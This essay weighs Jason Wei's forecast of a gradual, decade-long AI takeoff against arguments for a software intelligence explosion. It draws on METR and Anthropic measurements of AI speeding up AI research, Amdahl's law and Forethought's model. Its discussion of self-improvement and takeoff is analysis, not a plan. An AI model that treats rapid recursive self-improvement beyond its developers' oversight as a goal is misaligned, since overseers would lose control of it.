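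Her second cause is context, the information a model needs to do a task in a particular place. Programming is close to ideal in this respect because a model can read the whole codebase as text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University, who has to use several awkward websites, know which guidance is out of date and know whom to call for an exception. This kind of work can be hard for AI even though its result, such as whether a payment went through, may be easy to check.

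Her third cause is adversaries. A scientist who uses AI for research can assume that nobody is trying to mislead it, but a military user has to assume that someone is. A system that works well for the scientist may therefore be unusable for the military, even if the task is the same. Her fourth cause is physical work, the only one of the other three that is also among Wei's rules.

Toner thinks jaggedness may last. She is responding to people who expect AI systems that can replace any remote worker without changes to the workplace, and to others who expect automated AI research to fix whatever AI is still bad at. She accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive soon, but she argues that the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal before then.

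Some of the weaknesses of 2025 have since shrunk. Toner described a Gemini model that tried to sell merchandise online, could not click buttons properly and blamed bugs in the website. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without special knowledge. Particular weaknesses can disappear quickly, at least when a benchmark measures them. It is still unclear whether AI ability as a whole is becoming more even, because people then start giving models harder work.

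### Work that is hard to grade

Epoch AI tested this kind of work in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. By contrast, Latent Space had reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems.

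Verifier's law would predict high benchmark scores and weaker results on real work, because benchmarks are mostly easy to grade. But other explanations also fit the gap. Epoch's tasks were digital, which rules out the physical world as the cause, but they probably required more context than a maths problem and were less like what the models had seen in training. Toner's account would predict the same result.

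### Separating verifiability from data

Competition mathematics offers a partial test, because problems of different difficulty can be equally easy to check. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that the cost of getting a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on MATH 500 but only about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024, whose problems are generally harder. Both sets are trivial to grade with an answer key, so something other than verifiability must explain the difference.

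AlphaZero is the best evidence that verifiability matters separately from data, since it became superhuman with a perfect verifier and no human games. Essays are roughly the opposite case. Models are trained on a vast number of them and write fluently, although no program can reliably score an essay, so data can evidently produce a good deal of ability without a verifier. Most of the tasks in Wei's talk do not separate the two factors so clearly. Software, for example, has both plentiful data and good tests, while Tlingit has neither.

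In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks how well training on games and simulated environments, where data is easy to collect, transfers to messier tasks such as booking flights. If it transfers well, practising on verifiable tasks could make a model good at unverifiable ones, and a task's verifiability would matter much less than Wei's law implies. Cotra points out that there are hardly any good tests of transfer, because they require knowing what a model was trained on, and outsiders do not have that information.

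## The July 2025 argument against a fast takeoff

Wei explained why he doubted a fast takeoff in a post on X in July 2025, a few months before the Stanford talk. He wrote that AI systems could not yet train better AI systems, which he called self-improvement, and he thought it would matter enormously when they could. But he expected the change to take many years, "probably a decade", so progress would accelerate without a fast takeoff.

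### Wei's three reasons

Wei starts by arguing that a model's ability to improve itself is a matter of degree. If OpenAI put GPT-5 in charge of training GPT-6, GPT-5 would probably waste far more time and computing power than human researchers at first, and it would overtake them only after many trials.

Wei also expects some domains to be much harder to improve than others. A model that trains itself might first correct faults that developers already know how to fix, such as basic factual errors or a poor writing style. Maths and coding would take more work, though good methods exist. Its Tlingit would improve much later, because nobody knows how to make a model better at such a rare language except by collecting more data.

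Finally, he argues that progress depends on real experiments. If reading and theory were enough, the people who had read the most papers would be the best AI researchers, but people who run experiments came to dominate the field. A very intelligent system might design experiments two or even five times better than the best human researchers do, but it would still have to wait for the results.

The claim about poor early attempts concerns how long AI will take to become good at AI research, and the claim about domains concerns how widely the benefits will spread. Only the need for experiments limits the pace once AI is good at research, so most of the dispute with people who expect a fast takeoff is about experiments.

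### What counts as fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called the rise from human-level to far superhuman AI fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Wentworth about checking, prefers an economic test, in which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth the economy takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval.

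Journalists use "takeoff" more loosely. Fortune (2025) defined it as the moment AI begins to improve itself, and placed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the slow or "slowish" camp. Yet Altman had just written about the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month.

Wei did not say which definition he had in mind. A ten-year transition is certainly not fast in Bostrom's sense, but ruling out a takeoff that fast excludes very little, since many people who worry about takeoff expect it to last months or years. His figures are also compatible with very rapid change. If better experiments made progress five times faster, ten years of progress at the old pace would take two. That is moderate by Bostrom's definition, but it might well seem fast to a government trying to pass laws about it.

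It is also unclear when the decade begins. It could start in July 2025, when a model first trains its successor, or when a model first does so better than people can. Bostrom's takeoff starts at roughly human-level AI, so part of Wei's decade may come before it.

### How much waiting slows progress

Waiting for experiments limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten months, with five spent thinking and writing code and five spent waiting for runs to finish. An AI system that thinks infinitely fast would remove only the five months of thinking and coding, so the project would still take half as long as before. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the original time and thinking becomes s times faster, the project becomes 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

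That calculation assumes the AI system runs the same experiments as before. Wei suggested that it would design better ones, which can also reduce the waiting. In the last two rows of the table, "two times better" means half as many runs and "five times better" means a fifth as many, with runs done one after another.

| Change | Months thinking | Months waiting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 1 |
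| Thinking five times faster | 1 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Instant thinking, experiments two times better | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Instant thinking, experiments five times better | 0 | 1 | 10 |

On this reading, Wei's upper figure allows a decade of progress in one year. He may have meant something weaker by "better", and some runs, such as the months-long final training of a large model, would remain slow however well a system chose them. Still, his estimate of a decade requires most of the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to be unavoidable.

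Amdahl's law treats waiting as a strict bottleneck. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher who had asked how well training transfers between tasks, uses a less strict model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, and that more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. The rate at which researchers find better algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. With computing power fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The model puts no ceiling on the rate, but each further gain takes more labour than the last.

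### The case for an explosion

Researchers at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have made the most careful argument against Wei's conclusion. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automated AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and data so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

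Whether this happens depends on how fast AI systems' research output grows compared with the work needed for each further improvement. Suppose better software doubles the amount of research that AI systems do each month, but the easy discoveries run out, so the next doubling of software quality takes more work than the last. If it takes 1.4 times as much work, the systems finish it in about 70% of the time, and progress accelerates. If it takes four times as much work, they need twice as long, and progress slows. Davidson and Houlden use r for the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. In the simplest version of the model, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

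Their model also allows for the initial speed-up from automation, for diminishing returns when many AI researchers work in parallel, and for the distance to the physical limits of efficient software. They thought it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. They therefore forecast much faster progress than Wei does, but not the overnight change that "fast takeoff" often suggests.

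*From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a more confident case for a fast takeoff. Aschenbrenner imagines a laboratory with more than 100,000 times as many researchers as today, all of them AI systems. Algorithms had been improving about tenfold every two years, and he thinks such a workforce could achieve five tenfold improvements in a single year. That would be a decade of progress at the old pace, which is how long Wei expected self-improvement to take.

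This argument is weakest where it assumes that more researchers will lead to more progress. A hundred thousand researchers who share the same computers can't run a hundred thousand times as many experiments. For Aschenbrenner to be right, they would have to learn much more from each experiment, and Wei doubted that they could learn more than about five times as much.

### Lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches much the same conclusion as Wei in *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 essay on Interconnects. Lambert accepts that AI systems already help to build their successors. But an explosion also requires each generation to bring a larger improvement than the last, without the process losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent this and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

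One source of friction is that AI is best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. Leading researchers have to improve many things at once without making others worse, and a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. When Lambert was a doctoral student, he recalls, people had similar hopes for AutoML, a set of methods for automating the design of models, but it never changed his job. The argument resembles verifier's law applied to AI research, since a single number is easier to check than good overall judgement.

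Lambert also doubts that large numbers of AI agents will help as much as people hope. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects the models to have the same trouble, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas. The last source of friction, which he considers fairly minor, is competition for money and computing power inside companies, where people decide which expensive experiments to run.

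Lambert's essay gives more reasons than Wei's post but no more measurements. Lambert expects rapid progress for a year or more, and thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers by some definitions. But he rejects the idea that this progress would keep speeding itself up.

### Has AI been bad at training its successors?

Some direct evidence was available by late 2026. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

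AI took over some of the work while people kept the rest, which partly supports Wei's claim that self-improvement would not arrive all at once. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found something similar when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Some Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

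The speed of the change is harder to reconcile with a decade. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and it can't keep rising at that rate for many years because it cannot exceed 100%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation is a weak basis for a date, because the last part of the work may be much harder than the first. But the period in which AI is a poor AI researcher now looks more like a few years than ten.

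### Do domains still improve at different rates?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original measurements, time horizons doubled about every four months, or grew eightfold a year. METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

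The doubling time seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models did worse when METR gave them work that depends on judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

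Wei's claim about domains has therefore held up well, but it does not establish how much uneven progress would slow a takeoff. Self-improvement depends mainly on software and AI research, where AI is improving fastest, and a model can train a better one without speaking Tlingit. The poor evaluation designs matter more, because choosing what to measure is part of AI research. If that kind of judgement improves slowly, it will hold back self-improvement.

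### Have experiments held progress back?

In a survey about AI tools at work (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but getting only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from the work, depending on the question. The gap could arise because faster work has to wait for slower steps, as Wei's argument would suggest, or because people spend the saved time on less valuable tasks. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

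For AI research itself, the best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using an index that combines many benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in training compute did not explain the difference, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

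This was more than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Much of it also rests on tasks with clear answers, where verifier's law would predict the fastest progress.

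At face value, a doubled pace fits Wei's forecast of an acceleration. If the pace stayed doubled, ten years of progress would take five. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against his claim about experiments. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this.

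Cotra thinks the doubling implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total rate. Under her square-root model, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Because easy discoveries are also running out sooner, she estimates the multiple is now around ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

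Kwa (2026), a colleague at METR, reached a lower figure by another method. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. On standard economic assumptions, and if the code is of similar quality, he calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree.

Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's case for an explosion, was more cautious than Cotra. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that he now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He thinks the strictest views about bottlenecks are ruled out because extra labour has roughly doubled the pace without a matching acceleration in computing power. A shortage of computing power could still appear later, and he calls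 an explosion "far from inevitable".

His caution seems right. In the example where researchers spend half their time waiting, the pace can at most double, so a doubling doesn't yet distinguish that kind of bottleneck from Cotra's softer one. If the pace rises to three or four times the old rate while computing power grows no faster than before, that will be strong evidence against Wei's argument about experiments.

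### Automated AI research by 2027

Wei's expectation that AI could automate AI research by 2027 comes from summaries of the Stanford talk, so its exact wording is less certain than the post's. At first sight, it contradicts the forecast of a decade of gradual change.

The 2027 date and the decade are compatible if AI becomes able to do most of the research in 2027 and the effects take the decade to spread. AI research is digital, has plenty of data and often has clear metrics, so by Wei's rules of thumb it would be automated early. Other domains would follow at their own rates. A decade from the July 2025 post ends in 2035, about eight years after AI research is automated.

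The period of poor early attempts would be largely over, so those eight years depend almost entirely on experiments and on the difficulty of other domains. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without an explosion. Eight years at that pace would bring 16 to 24 years of progress at the old rate. Wei could still call this gradual, since it would be spread over eight years, but the change would be far larger than "probably a decade" suggests.

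### Sudden abilities and gradual self-improvement

The post is also in some tension with Wei's 2022 work on abilities, such as arithmetic, that appear suddenly as models grow. In the post, he was sure that GPT-5 would not go suddenly from being unable to train GPT-6 to doing it very well. He did not explain why the ability to train a successor should develop differently from arithmetic.

Part of the answer is that the earlier finding was about how performance on single tasks changes with model size. AI research consists of many tasks, and Wei had argued in 2023 that average performance can improve smoothly while performance on individual tasks jumps. A graph of performance against model size also gives little indication of how many months a sharp rise will take.

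But averaging does not help if every step has to succeed. Suppose training a new model takes 20 independent steps, and a person has to intervene whenever one goes wrong. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes without help in only 12% of attempts. At 99%, it finishes without help in 82%, and the expected number of interventions falls from 2 to 0.2. Fully autonomous research could therefore appear quite suddenly, even if AI's help to researchers had been growing steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain emergence.

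Anthropic's figures may show this effect. Work counts as "led" by Claude only above some threshold, so the share of work it led can jump from under 1% to 26% even when the underlying ability has improved much less. METR's estimate of the overall pace, which does not depend on such a threshold, only doubled.

The pace of the whole field can change abruptly too. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, reasoning models such as o1 brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster than other models'. The fourth showed no acceleration. People developed those models, so this isn't self-improvement, but it shows that one new method can change the pace within months. Wei's argument doesn't rule out an AI system discovering another such method.

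Wei wrote that with "more wisdom now compared to the GPT-4 days" it was obvious that takeoff would not be fast. This suggests that he once found a fast takeoff more plausible, but it is his own recollection, and no dated forecast from that period shows what he believed. In the Stanford talk he still doubted a fast takeoff. When he joined Mercor in November 2026, he spoke about the importance of data, which fits his view that some domains will improve only as people collect more of it. He does not appear to have said publicly whether METR's findings have changed his estimate of a decade.
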